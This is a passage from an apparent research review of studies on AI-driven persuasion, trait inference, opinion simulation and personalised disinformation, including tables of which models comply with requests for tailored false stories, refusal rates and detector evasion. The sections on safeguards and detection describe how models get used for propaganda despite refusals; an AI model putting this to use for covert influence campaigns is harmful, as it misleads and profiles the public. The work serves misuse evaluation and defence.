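Chen and colleagues tested whether these findings hold for newer models. They ran two experiments in August and November 2025, with 19,145 participants and seven models: Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3, and Grok 4. The conversations covered two American issues: a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour and cheaper in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured the share of people who took the side the model argued for, so the results are not comparable with the average shifts from the UK.

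In the first experiment, the models moved opinion on tuition by 20.3 points on average, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds moved it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models moved opinion by 13.6 points. The campaign video for this issue failed to play, leaving participants with a blank page, so the team used results from an earlier study. After adjusting for differences between the participants, they estimated that the video would have moved opinion by 5.9 points. A typical conversation involved seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, which is far more exposure than a short advert provides, so the comparison does not show that models are more persuasive per minute.

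In the second experiment, the models argued against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The researchers included no measure of model size, so this ranking cannot show whether larger models did better. The companies' safeguards almost never stopped the models from arguing as instructed. Every model did so in the first experiment, and the only exception in the second was one conversation in which Claude discussed both sides.

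Half of the conversations used the same information prompt as the UK study. On average, the prompt made no difference to the persuasive effect. It reduced the effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 with GPT-4.1 and from 20.4 to 11.0 with GPT-5. It increased the effect from 17.4 to 20.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, in the second experiment, from 10.4 to 13.7 with Grok 4. Results for the two Gemini models were mixed.

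Chen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of the information prompt depends on the model. The evidence that it hurt the GPT models is stronger than the evidence that it helped the others. In the first experiment, the gains for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 were less than one point, well within the margin of error. In the second, they were larger but much less certain. But the harm to the GPT models is surprising, because older GPT models were among those that benefited most from the same prompt in the UK.

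The prompt also changed which model was most persuasive. In the second experiment, GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. Averaging the results over prompts hides this change. An operator who copied the best prompt from the UK study would have made GPT-5 about half as effective.

The topics may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. The UK experiments covered hundreds of positions, many of them probably unfamiliar to participants, while most Americans have already heard arguments about the minimum wage. Facts may persuade more when they are new. But the difference in topics cannot explain why the same prompt had such different effects on different models arguing about the same two issues.

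To look for other explanations, the team had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations on ten persuasion strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable association with changes in opinion. Rebutting the participant was associated with smaller changes, and urging them to act, such as by signing a petition, was associated with the largest. GPT-5 urged action far more than usual when given the plain prompt, which might be why it did so well. The cause could also run the other way, since a model may be more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who has already started to agree.

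## How well models infer who people are and what they think

In the UK experiments on conversation, the researchers supplied the personal information used for tailoring. Propagandists rarely have such information about their audience. Language models can supply part of it, either by inferring a person's traits from their writing or by predicting how a group would answer a question.

### Inferring traits from posts

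*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. In one example, an online comment complains about a junction on the writer's way to work where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. The comment names no city, but GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

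The team collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and worked out by hand what they could about eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. Nine models then read the comments and guessed the same traits. Llama-2 got 51% right with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. GPT-4 got 85.5% right overall, with accuracy ranging from 63% for income to 98% for sex. The team estimated that a model cost a hundredth as much as a human reader and took 1/240 of the time. When a commercial anonymisation tool removed explicit references to places, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from 86% to 55%.

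Within the Llama-2 family, the model with ten times the parameters scored 15 percentage points higher. OpenAI has not disclosed how large GPT-4 is or how it was trained, so its further lead may not come from size. The scores also overstate what a model could learn about a typical user, because they cover only the traits that a human reader felt fairly sure of, about two of the eight per profile, and the team chose forums where people were likely to reveal these traits. None of the eight traits was a political opinion.

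Later work suggests that size is a weaker guide to how well a model makes these inferences. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 525 synthetic texts. Larger models generally did better within a family, but Llama-2-13B did much worse than several smaller models from other families, and Gemma-4-12B beat the larger Qwen3-14B. Models trained on more text also tended to do better. Gemma's result needs some caution because the team used Gemma-4-12B to judge the free-text answers, including its own.

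Differences between models also depend on how obvious the clues are. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine open-weight models of 8 to 36 billion parameters on their ability to infer ethnic and cultural background from résumés without identifying details. With the strongest clues, every model was right every time. With the faintest, the success rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models. The roughly fourfold difference in size is unlikely to explain that gap alone. An operator profiling people who write openly about their lives could therefore use almost any recent model, but the choice of model matters much more for people who reveal little about themselves.

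The method of prompting seems to matter less. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using GPT-4o to profile people, one of which was to give it all of a user's posts. On synthetic profiles, the three methods scored 87% to 89%. On real Reddit histories, giving the model every post was the most accurate method, at 95% for age and sex among users whom all three methods could handle. However, it failed for seven of 208 users because their histories were too long for the model to read at once. The clues were concentrated, and the team's own system typically based its guess on about 3% of a person's posts.

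Models can also identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts. Lermen and Carlini (2026) report in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that an AI agent with internet access re-identified pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News with high precision, work that would take a human investigator hours. An operator who has a person's name may be able to find other records about them instead of guessing what they are like.

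High average accuracy can hide errors about unusual people. For instance, formal writing often comes from older authors, so a model that relies on this pattern will usually be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on texts chosen to break the pattern and found that they misjudged the author's age and that their confidence poorly predicted whether they were right. A campaign that trusted these guesses would tailor some messages to the wrong age.

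### A scaling law for opinion

Knowing that a reader is a 60-year-old woman in rural Canada helps a campaign only if it also knows what such people tend to think. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested how models' knowledge of what groups of people think grows with training compute. They used 85 models that shared a design and a source of training text, with 0.2 to 12 billion parameters and 10^18 to 10^20 training operations. For each compute budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text, then measured how the best models' error changed as the budget grew.

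They gave the models three tasks:

| Task | Data | What the model predicts | Variation in error explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | World Values Survey, 17 countries and regions | How a demographic group's answers divide between the options | 85% |
| Behaviour | Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments | A participant's next choice | 97% |
| Change over time | Americans' Changing Lives, a survey that has followed the same people since 1986 | A person's answer in 2019, given their earlier answers | 88% |

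In all three, error fell along a roughly straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales:

log(*L*) ≈ *β* log(*C*) + *α*

Here *L* is the model's error, *C* is training compute, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. A negative *β* means more compute reduces error. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^*β*, so if *β* were −0.25, each tenfold increase would cut the error by 44%.

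None of these models was trained to predict surveys. They learned to do so from ordinary web text, which surprised the researchers. But the models were tiny by current standards. None was trained with more than 10^20 operations, about one three-thousandth of what GPT-3 took in 2020.

### Where more compute helps less

Ziems and colleagues tested 35 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters to see how stronger models perform. The models came from seven families with different training, so the team could not isolate the effect of compute. Instead, they tested whether models that do well on general tests of knowledge and reasoning also predict opinion well.

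General ability explained 60% of the variation in how well models predicted Canadian opinion, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The team suspected that training text explained the difference, so they counted mentions of each region's largest cities in a sample of web text. The more often a region's cities appeared, the more closely accuracy followed general ability (a correlation of 0.7). An operator who switches to a more capable model can therefore expect it to predict Canadian opinion more accurately, but cannot count on the same improvement for Pakistan.

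Even the best predictions were rough. The team measured error as the divergence between the real and predicted splits of answers, where zero is a perfect match. The lowest average error of any model was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. If a group is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, an error of 0.23 is about as bad as predicting an 80–20 split, and 0.48 about as bad as predicting 89–11.

The team estimates that the error for Myanmar could approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute. This is probably too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that error falls by a fixed 0.25 with every tenfold increase in compute. Under the formula above, error shrinks by a fixed proportion and never reaches zero. If −0.25 is the *β* in that formula and the trend holds that far, 83 times the compute would reduce the error from 0.48 to about 0.16, which would still be a large improvement.

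Models improve much more slowly at predicting how people change over the years. The best model chose the right answer for 2019 in 65% of cases. The team estimates that another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times the compute, and that accuracy would level off at about 77% regardless of compute.

For about a third of the psychology experiments, the team expects no improvement from scale alone. These include some studies of risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a safe option to a gamble, and a game in which people could use what they learned about one option to guess the value of others. The team then trained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on data from the experiments and re-examined five of the hardest cases. Larger models did significantly better in only one, a game in which people chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. That study looked at differences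 between players, such as how strongly they prefer rewards sooner. For the other four, neither more parameters nor relevant training closed the gap over the range of sizes tested.

### What post-training does to the range of opinion

All 35 of these models were base models, which have only been pretrained and so imitate the many kinds of people who wrote their training text. Ziems and colleagues chose them because earlier studies had found that post-training makes a model's simulated opinions less varied. The scaling law may therefore not apply to the chatbots most people use, which are post-trained.

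Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, give an example of the loss of variety. They had GPT-4.1, a post-trained model, vote in the 2024 US presidential election as 1,000 simulated residents of each of nine states. Given only each resident's age, race, sex and state, it got the winner right in eight states. But 98.2% of its simulated Californians voted for Kamala Harris and none for Donald Trump, when the actual shares were 58.7% and 38.5%. A campaign using the simulation to look for persuadable Republicans in California would have found no Republicans. All of the simulated Black voters supported Harris, compared with 83% in reality.

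Li and Yao did not compare GPT-4.1 with its base version, so post-training may not have caused all of this. An operator with an open-weight model could avoid the problem by using the base version, although base models are worse at following instructions.

### More detail about the person

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes the profile rather than the model, with the subtitle claim that a more detailed and realistic profile "is all you need". In the study, models took personality tests as invented people. As the profiles became richer, the simulated personalities became more stable and easier to tell apart, and their variation with age came closer to human data. But a model can be consistent and still portray a person inaccurately, and a personality test does not measure political opinion.

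Tests against real opinions give less support to the claim. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, compared the answers of two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, with real answers to 42 questions from a survey of 30 European countries. When the models were given only age and sex, their rankings of countries were unrelated to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the name of the country raised the correlation to 0.52. Profiles with up to 20 facts, such as income, education and political leaning, brought no consistent further gain. The models predicted individuals' answers very poorly in every condition, and averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries gave more accurate national figures than either model. Larger models might make better use of the extra facts, but Wang did not test any.

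More detail can even make predictions worse. When Li and Yao added facts such as income, education and marital status to their simulated voters, GPT-4.1 predicted only five of the nine states correctly. However, another model had invented these facts and may have made the voters more left-leaning. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) also reports that extra demographic attributes can reduce a model's agreement with human judgements, such as whether a text is offensive.

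The relevance of the information seems to matter more than the amount. Li and Yao also had GPT-4.1 predict how 100 real people had answered questions about health care. Telling the model what those people had said about their own health habits and beliefs raised its accuracy from 59% to 75% on whether modern medical treatments are worth the cost, a question that splits Americans almost evenly. On childhood vaccines, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, but 90% of those surveyed gave the same answer, so guessing that answer every time would have been nearly as accurate.

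Simulations based on long interviews or a person's earlier survey answers do better still. According to Wang, these simulations have matched people's answers 82% to 86% as well as the same people matched their own answers two weeks later. But *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a newer study in which such "digital twins" did not yet reproduce the views of the people they represented. A few of a person's old posts about an issue may therefore be more useful to a propagandist than a long list of demographic facts.

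### Testing messages on simulated audiences

If a model can answer as a member of the public would, a campaign can use it to test messages before releasing them. The campaign compares a simulated audience's opinions with and without each message, then keeps the message with the largest predicted effect. Finding the best of several drafts normally takes real readers, but a simulated audience might make them unnecessary.

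*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can predict how people will respond. The researchers collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and had GPT-4 simulate people's responses in each condition. Its predictions of 469 effects correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation stayed high for studies published after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply reproducing results it had been trained on. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85.

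Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This matters little for choosing between drafts, because doubling every effect leaves their order unchanged, but it matters more for deciding whether a campaign is worth running.

The gain from using a simulated audience to choose between drafts depends on how accurately it ranks them, as with the reward model that chose between replies in the UK experiments. In the single-message experiment, the best of three messages would have beaten the average by about 2.9 points. If a simulated audience's predictions have a correlation of *r* with the true effects, choosing the message it ranks highest gains about 2.9 × *r* points, which is 2.5 points if *r* is 0.85 and 0.9 points if *r* is 0.3.

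The lower figure may be closer to what a propagandist would get. The 0.85 comes from experiments on many different subjects, and it is probably easier to tell a strong intervention on one subject from a weak one on another than to rank three versions of the same argument. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 15 "megastudies", which are closer to a propagandist's task because they compare many ways of achieving the same goal. The correlations were lower there, though still comparable to those of pooled experts.

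Little of this research isolates the effect of size. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of the effects in one large experiment. GPT-3.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.07 with the results, while GPT-4's had 0.89 and human experts' had 0.87. But this was a single experiment, and the two models differ in more than size. Ashokkumar and colleagues also got high correlations from open-weight models, so an operator would not need a company's service to make such forecasts.

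Safeguards on what a model will write offer little protection against its use to select harmful messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley notes that a model that refuses to write such messages might still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set.

### Opinions and changes of opinion

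Predicting what people think is a different task from predicting what would change their minds. Suppose that in the town voting on a water-treatment plant, pensioners and parents both rate the statement "The town should reject the plant" at 40 out of 100. A message about bills would move pensioners by six points and parents by one, while a message about lorries would do the reverse. A model that predicts 40 for both groups is perfectly accurate, but its predictions don't help the campaign choose which message to send to each group. An ordinary opinion survey records only the ratings, so a model can become very good at predicting surveys without learning how much each message would move each group.

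Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, tested both tasks on the same people. In their original experiment, participants rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw how several other people had rated it, and could then change their rating. The team gave 12 models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 participants and took the models through the same steps.

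The models predicted initial opinions poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.31 between a model's ratings and those of the people it was imitating. They also predicted changes of opinion poorly. They changed their ratings more than the participants did, and 11 of the 12 models moved towards the group more consistently. A campaign that relied on these models to simulate its audience would overestimate how readily people follow the group.

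Larger models were not reliably better at matching the real spread of initial opinions. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 came much closer than the 4-billion version, but the 8- and 70-billion versions of Llama 3 were almost equally far off. The participants saw only other people's ratings, so the experiment tested conformity rather than how people respond to an argument.

The difficulty is greater for tailoring than for generic messages, because tailoring depends on how a message's effect varies between audiences. This is an example of what statisticians call an interaction, where the effect of one thing depends on another. *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Most of these interactions probably had nothing to do with audiences,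 and interactions are harder to measure in people too, so some of the original findings may have been wrong. But if the same gap exists for political messages, simulated audiences will be more useful for finding one message that works for everyone than for finding the right message for each group.

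## How well models write for a chosen audience

Knowing an audience helps a campaign only if the model can use that knowledge to write a message for that audience. Researchers test this ability by asking models to write for a named group and scoring how well the text fits that group.

### A scale for fit

Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, introduced a scale from 0 to 3 for how well a text is tailored to its intended group. A text scores 0 if it shows no tailoring, 1 if it shows a little, 2 if the tailoring is illogical or sounds forced, and 3 if the tailoring is good.

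The team had six models write English news articles supporting six false stories, such as the claim that planes spray chemtrails. Each request named either no audience or one of seven groups (European conservatives, European liberals, students, parents, seniors, and rural and urban residents), with or without a description of the group. This produced 2,268 articles.

Three models scored the articles, and five of the researchers scored 109 of them by hand as a check. The models' average scores correlated at 0.76 with the researchers' averages, but the two rounded to the same number only 56% of the time. The models were much more reliable at judging whether a text was tailored at all, agreeing with the researchers 92% of the time.

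Five of the six models mostly wrote well-tailored articles when they complied. The sixth, Falcon, did worst, although its 40 billion parameters made it larger than three of the others. However, it was also an older model. Adding a description of the target group improved the fit. Articles for European conservatives scored highest, and those for students and urban residents lowest.

### Sixteen models in ten languages

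*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities Targeting Groups* (Macko, 2026) used the same scale and six stories to compare 16 open-weight models, including several sizes from the same families. The models wrote 17,280 texts in English, Estonian, Ukrainian and seven Central European languages. Each text had to suit a platform (Mastodon, Telegram or X), and two thirds also had to suit either European conservatives or urban residents, the groups with the highest and lowest scores in the earlier study. Half the texts were supposed to support the false story and half to oppose it.

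Three judge models, none of which had written any of the texts, gave each text one score for its fit to the group and another for its fit to the platform, with the majority verdict deciding each score. The table shows the average of these two scores, along with a fluency score from 0 to 1 based on whether the judges found the language acceptable by a native speaker's standards.

| Model | Fit, all languages | Fit, English | Fit, other nine languages | Fluency |
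|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.54 | 2.01 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 1.98 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.38 | 2.06 | 1.31 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.73 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.21 | 2.58 | 2.17 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.10 | 2.50 | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
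| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 0.80 | 2.31 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.78 | 1.74 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.74 | 1.60 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

Across all ten languages, larger models usually scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. Qwen3's score rose from 0.54 at 1.7 billion parameters to 1.38 at 32 billion. Macko calls Gemma-2-27B the sole exception, but Gemma-3-4B also scored slightly higher than Gemma-3-27B.

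A model's generation mattered at least as much as its size. Gemma-3-4B scored higher than every model with 27 billion parameters or more. Llama-3.3-70B scored twice as high as the older Llama-3.1-70B, which is the same size. Part of that gap probably comes from refusals, since Llama-3.1-70B refused about a third of the time and Llama-3.3-70B almost never did.

Even so, most of these models tailored their texts poorly. Among texts with a named audience, the judges found at least some fit to the platform in 47% and to the audience itself in only 37%.

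### Fit and fluency

Some of the low scores have little to do with audiences. Llama-3.2-1B wrote in the requested language only about half the time, and most of its texts contained noise, such as stray code or redundant material. Gemma-2-27B often failed to translate and added so much surplus text that its posts averaged 428 words. Across the 16 models, the fluency and fit scores in the table correlate at about 0.9. In the single-message experiment, too, small models often did badly because they failed to write a competent message.

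Most of the advantage of size disappears in English, where the comparison is fairer because the texts contained very little noise. The Qwen3 models are the best test because they never refused. Their English scores were 2.01, 1.98 and 2.06, even though the largest has 19 times as many parameters as the smallest. In the other nine languages, the same increase in size more than tripled the score, from 0.37 to 1.31. Llama-3.1 scored 1.00 in English at both sizes, though refusals may have lowered the larger version's score. Each model wrote only 72 English texts for a named audience, so small differences could be chance. Still, a larger Qwen3 model might help a propagandist a lot in Slovak but only a little in English.

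Macko repeated the comparison without texts that contained noise or refusals and found the same main patterns. But this doesn't exclude texts with awkward grammar, so a weak command of the language may still explain part of the effect of model size.

Fluency doesn't fully explain audience fit either. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-4B were equally fluent, but Gemma-3-4B scored twice as high for audience fit, with about a seventeenth of the parameters. This may be because its texts were longer, averaging 340 words compared with 115 for Llama-3.3-70B, which left more room to mention the audience. But a third of these texts were meant for X, which has a tighter length limit than the other two platforms, so a model can have a high average score even if some of its posts are too long to use.

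A text can also suit its audience but argue for the wrong side. When the models were supposed to oppose a false story, about as many of their texts supported it as opposed it.

### More detailed audiences

In *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) used much more specific audiences. They combined six countries, five generations and five political positions into 150 personas, such as a right-wing American baby boomer. Eight models wrote about 1.6 million texts in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi, based on 324 false stories. A judge model then assessed whether each text reflected the persona's country, generation and politics.

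| Model | Country | Generation | Politics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 99% | 85% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 79% | 79% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 52% | 76% | 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89% | 30% | 63% | 61% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 93% | 30% | 50% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 15% | 48% | 45% |
| Llama-3-8B | 78% | 16% | 37% | 44% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 64% | 23% | 37% | 41% |

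The three commercial models did best overall. Their lead was smallest in tailoring to country, perhaps because the instructions required every model to mention nationalities, and largest in tailoring to generation, which calls for subtler cues. This is consistent with more capable models being better at the harder parts of tailoring. But their sizes are undisclosed, and training clearly matters too, since Qwen-2.5-7B and Vicuna-1.5-7B scored 20 points apart despite being the same size.

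If a draft is usable only when it reflects the reader's generation, Grok-2 writes about 1.2 drafts for each usable one and Gemma-2-9B writes about 6.5. GPT-4o wrote nearly 200,000 texts in this study for $540, or about a quarter of a cent each, so finding the usable drafts costs more than generating them. Finding them requires a person who knows the audience or a judge model that can stand in for one.

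### What the judges reward

A judge model may not be a reliable substitute for such a reader, because even people struggle to agree on what counts as tailored. Leite and colleagues had pairs of fluent speakers label a sample of texts. Agreement within the pairs ranged from 0.10 for Hindi to 0.48 for Portuguese, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge model, Qwen-2.5-7B, matched the final human labels only moderately well, and it was also one of the eight models being tested.

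Macko and Pulver (2025) point out in *PerQ* that no standard measure exists of how well a text fits its audience. As an alternative to using several judge models, they offer a small model that learns to predict the majority verdict of three larger ones. This saves computing time, but the small model will also learn any mistakes that the larger ones share.

Another problem with the 0-to-3 scale is that it gives forced or illogical tailoring a 2 but light tailoring only a 1. In the water-plant campaign, "As a proud pensioner who remembers better days, you must reject this plant" could therefore score higher than a plain sentence about rising bills, even though many pensioners might find it patronising.

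Tailored texts often rely on obvious signals. Leite and colleagues found that tailored texts mentioned more people, places and organisations than generic ones (2.05 per text versus 1.51) and used more words for community and ethnicity. Texts for baby boomers contained many more words about memory and nostalgia, and texts for Generation Z contained more internet slang. A judge that looks for explicit cues will rate such writing highly whether or not baby boomers like it.

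Some of these cues are stereotypes. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large write climate messages for men and women of different ages. Messages for men and young people tended to be more assertive, while those for women and older people tended to emphasize warmth, care and tradition more. The differences grew when the models also received a theme and a region, as they might in a real campaign. All three models are large, so the study can't show whether small models stereotype less.

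Two other studies are relevant to that question, though both had models play a person rather than write to one. *Persona Lenses* (2026) used web pages about sports, fashion and finance to test models that process both images and text. The difference between personas was 4 to 16 times as large with a 32-billion-parameter model as with a 4-billion-parameter one. This could mean that the larger model imitates people more accurately, or that it exaggerates how much they differ.

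In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open-weight models describe themselves and answer survey questions as members of various ethnic and gender groups. They measured stereotyping, the variety of the answers and how closely the survey answers matched those of real people. OLMo-2-7B did best, ahead of larger models such as Llama-3.3-70B. If the same holds when models write for an audience, a larger model could exaggerate a group's traits, producing texts that look more tailored but suit its real members less well.

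Fit scores are also not evidence of persuasion. Leite and colleagues found that tailored texts contained 42% more persuasion techniques than generic ones, but this figure counts rhetorical devices, not their effect on readers. In the UK conversation experiments, some well-known persuasion strategies did worse than telling the model to be persuasive.

### Small models playing a part

A covert campaign also needs each fake account to sound like one consistent person, which is a different skill from writing for a particular reader. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether four small models can do this on ordinary hardware. Three had 24 to 30 billion parameters. The fourth was Gemini Nano, which comes with Chrome and whose size Google has not disclosed.

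The models played eight characters, each with a political position, a style and a tone, such as an aggressive, sarcastic far-right account. They replied to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Half of their replies were to the original post, and half were to the comment that the original poster had found most convincing.

A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it matched its character. The four models averaged between 4.1 and 4.4, and differences between models accounted for at most 5% of the variation in the scores for character and ideology. Character design mattered more. When the judge could also see the discussion, scores rose for an empathetic, motivational moderate but fell for characters that relied on sarcasm or condescension.

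Disagreement made the characters more extreme. When far-left and far-right characters replied to the original post, 42% to 64% of their replies were extreme, depending on the model. When they replied to the winning comment, 69% to 85% of their replies were extreme.

Olejnik concludes that small models are good enough to run believable personas. The scores support this for short replies in English, but they don't show that size is irrelevant, because the study didn't include a large model for comparison. Each reply was also independent of the others, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model can stay in character through weeks of posting. Qwen3-30B judged the replies and was also one of the four models tested. It gave its own replies the lowest scores for character, so it did not obviously favour itself, but nobody checked its scores against human judgement.

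### Refusals and detection

Models refused requests for tailored disinformation slightly less often than generic ones. Zugecova and colleagues report that refusals fell from 5.2% when the request named no audience to 4.5% when it named a group and 3.5% when it also described the group. These figures appear to be shares of all the articles in the study. Each type of request made up a third of the total, so the refusal rates within each type were probably about 16%, 14% and 11%. Most of the refusals came from Gemma-2-27B.

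Leite and colleagues found a similar change in a much larger study. When requests were tailored, the share of responses that contained the false article without any warning or refusal rose from 78% to 82%, with increases in seven of the eight models. The cause can't be determined from either study. Tailored requests are also longer, and Zugecova and colleagues note that length alone might affect how a model responds.

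The difference is small compared with the gaps between models. *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report from the NATO-accredited research centre StratCom COE, gives eight leading models vulnerability scores from 5.75% to 80%. In Olejnik's study, the small models never refused in 11,520 replies.

Tailoring also made English disinformation slightly harder to detect. The three detection programs used by Zugecova and colleagues caught an average of 91% of the generic articles and 88% of those tailored with a detailed description. The best program caught more than 99% of both.

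In the ten-language study, detectors caught 75% of the texts with no named audience, 76% of those for urban residents and 78% of those for conservatives. Asking for a tailored text therefore did not make it harder to detect, but successful tailoring may have. After removing noise and refusals, Macko found that detectors caught 80% of the texts with no fit to the group and 72% of those with a good fit. The gap was much wider for fit to a platform, at 93% and 67%. Some of this probably reflects length, since short posts give a detector less text to analyze.

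Texts from larger models were not consistently harder to detect. The detection rate fell from 96% for Qwen3-1.7B to 74% for Qwen3-32B, but rose from 70% for Llama-3.1-8B to 82% for Llama-3.1-70B. Gemma-3-27B, one of the two best models at tailoring, had the lowest rate, at 56% overall and 37% for its English texts.

These programs examine one text at a time. Olejnik suggests looking at an account's whole history instead, because a model playing a character may be more consistent than a real person. The study didn't measure how consistent real people are, so it is unclear how many genuine users with fixed opinions this method would flag.

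## Whether tailored messages persuade more than generic ones

A message can be well tailored to its readers and still persuade no more of them than a generic one would. A hypothetical example shows how, and what to look for in the experiments.

### The arithmetic of matching

Suppose a campaign has two messages for an audience made up of two equal groups. The messages move opinion by these numbers of points:

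| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Message B | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Sending either message A or message B to everyone moves opinion by 4 points. Sending A to group 1 and B to group 2 moves it by 5.5 points, so perfect matching adds 1.5 points.

Real campaigns make mistakes. People who receive the wrong message move by only 2.5 points on average (3 in group 1 and 2 in group 2). If the campaign puts 80% of people in the right group, the average effect is

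0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 4.9,

and the gain falls from 1.5 points to 0.9.

Now suppose a third message moves both groups by 5 points. Perfect matching beats sending this generic message to everyone by only 0.5 points, and matching with 80% accuracy does slightly worse than the generic message.

More generally, let *m* be the effect of a correctly matched message, *w* the effect of a wrongly matched one and *g* the effect of the best generic message. Matching beats the generic message only if its accuracy is above

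(*g* − *w*) / (*m* − *w*).

In the example, the campaign needs more than 50% accuracy, the rate expected from a coin toss, to beat message A, and more than 83% to beat the third message. If *g* is larger than *m*, even perfect information about the audience is not enough.

For tailoring to help, different messages must also work best for different groups. If message A moved two groups by 6 and 4 points and message B moved them by 5 and 3, the first group would be easier to persuade, but A would be the better choice for both. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites several earlier studies suggesting that this is usual in politics. In those studies, messages that persuaded one demographic group tended to persuade the others by similar amounts.

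The same three numbers matter when a model writes a new message for each reader instead of choosing from a fixed set. In the example, correctly matched messages beat wrongly matched ones by 3 points but beat a generic message by at most 1.5. An experiment that compares only matched and mismatched messages could show a large benefit even if one good generic message would have worked better than either.

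### Political messages from GPT-4

Hackenburg and Margetts tested all three kinds of message on 8,587 Americans in 2023. Participants reported up to ten facts about themselves, including age, education, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four issues, while they took the survey. Most people got a message tailored to one to nine of their real attributes. Others got a generic message, a message tailored to attributes they did not have, or no message. The table shows the persuasive effect in percentage points.

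| Issue | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, correctly tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than generic ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). The generic message did significantly better on China and NATO. On digital privacy, the tailored message did better than the generic one, but so did a message tailored to someone else, so matching the message to the reader cannot explain the difference.

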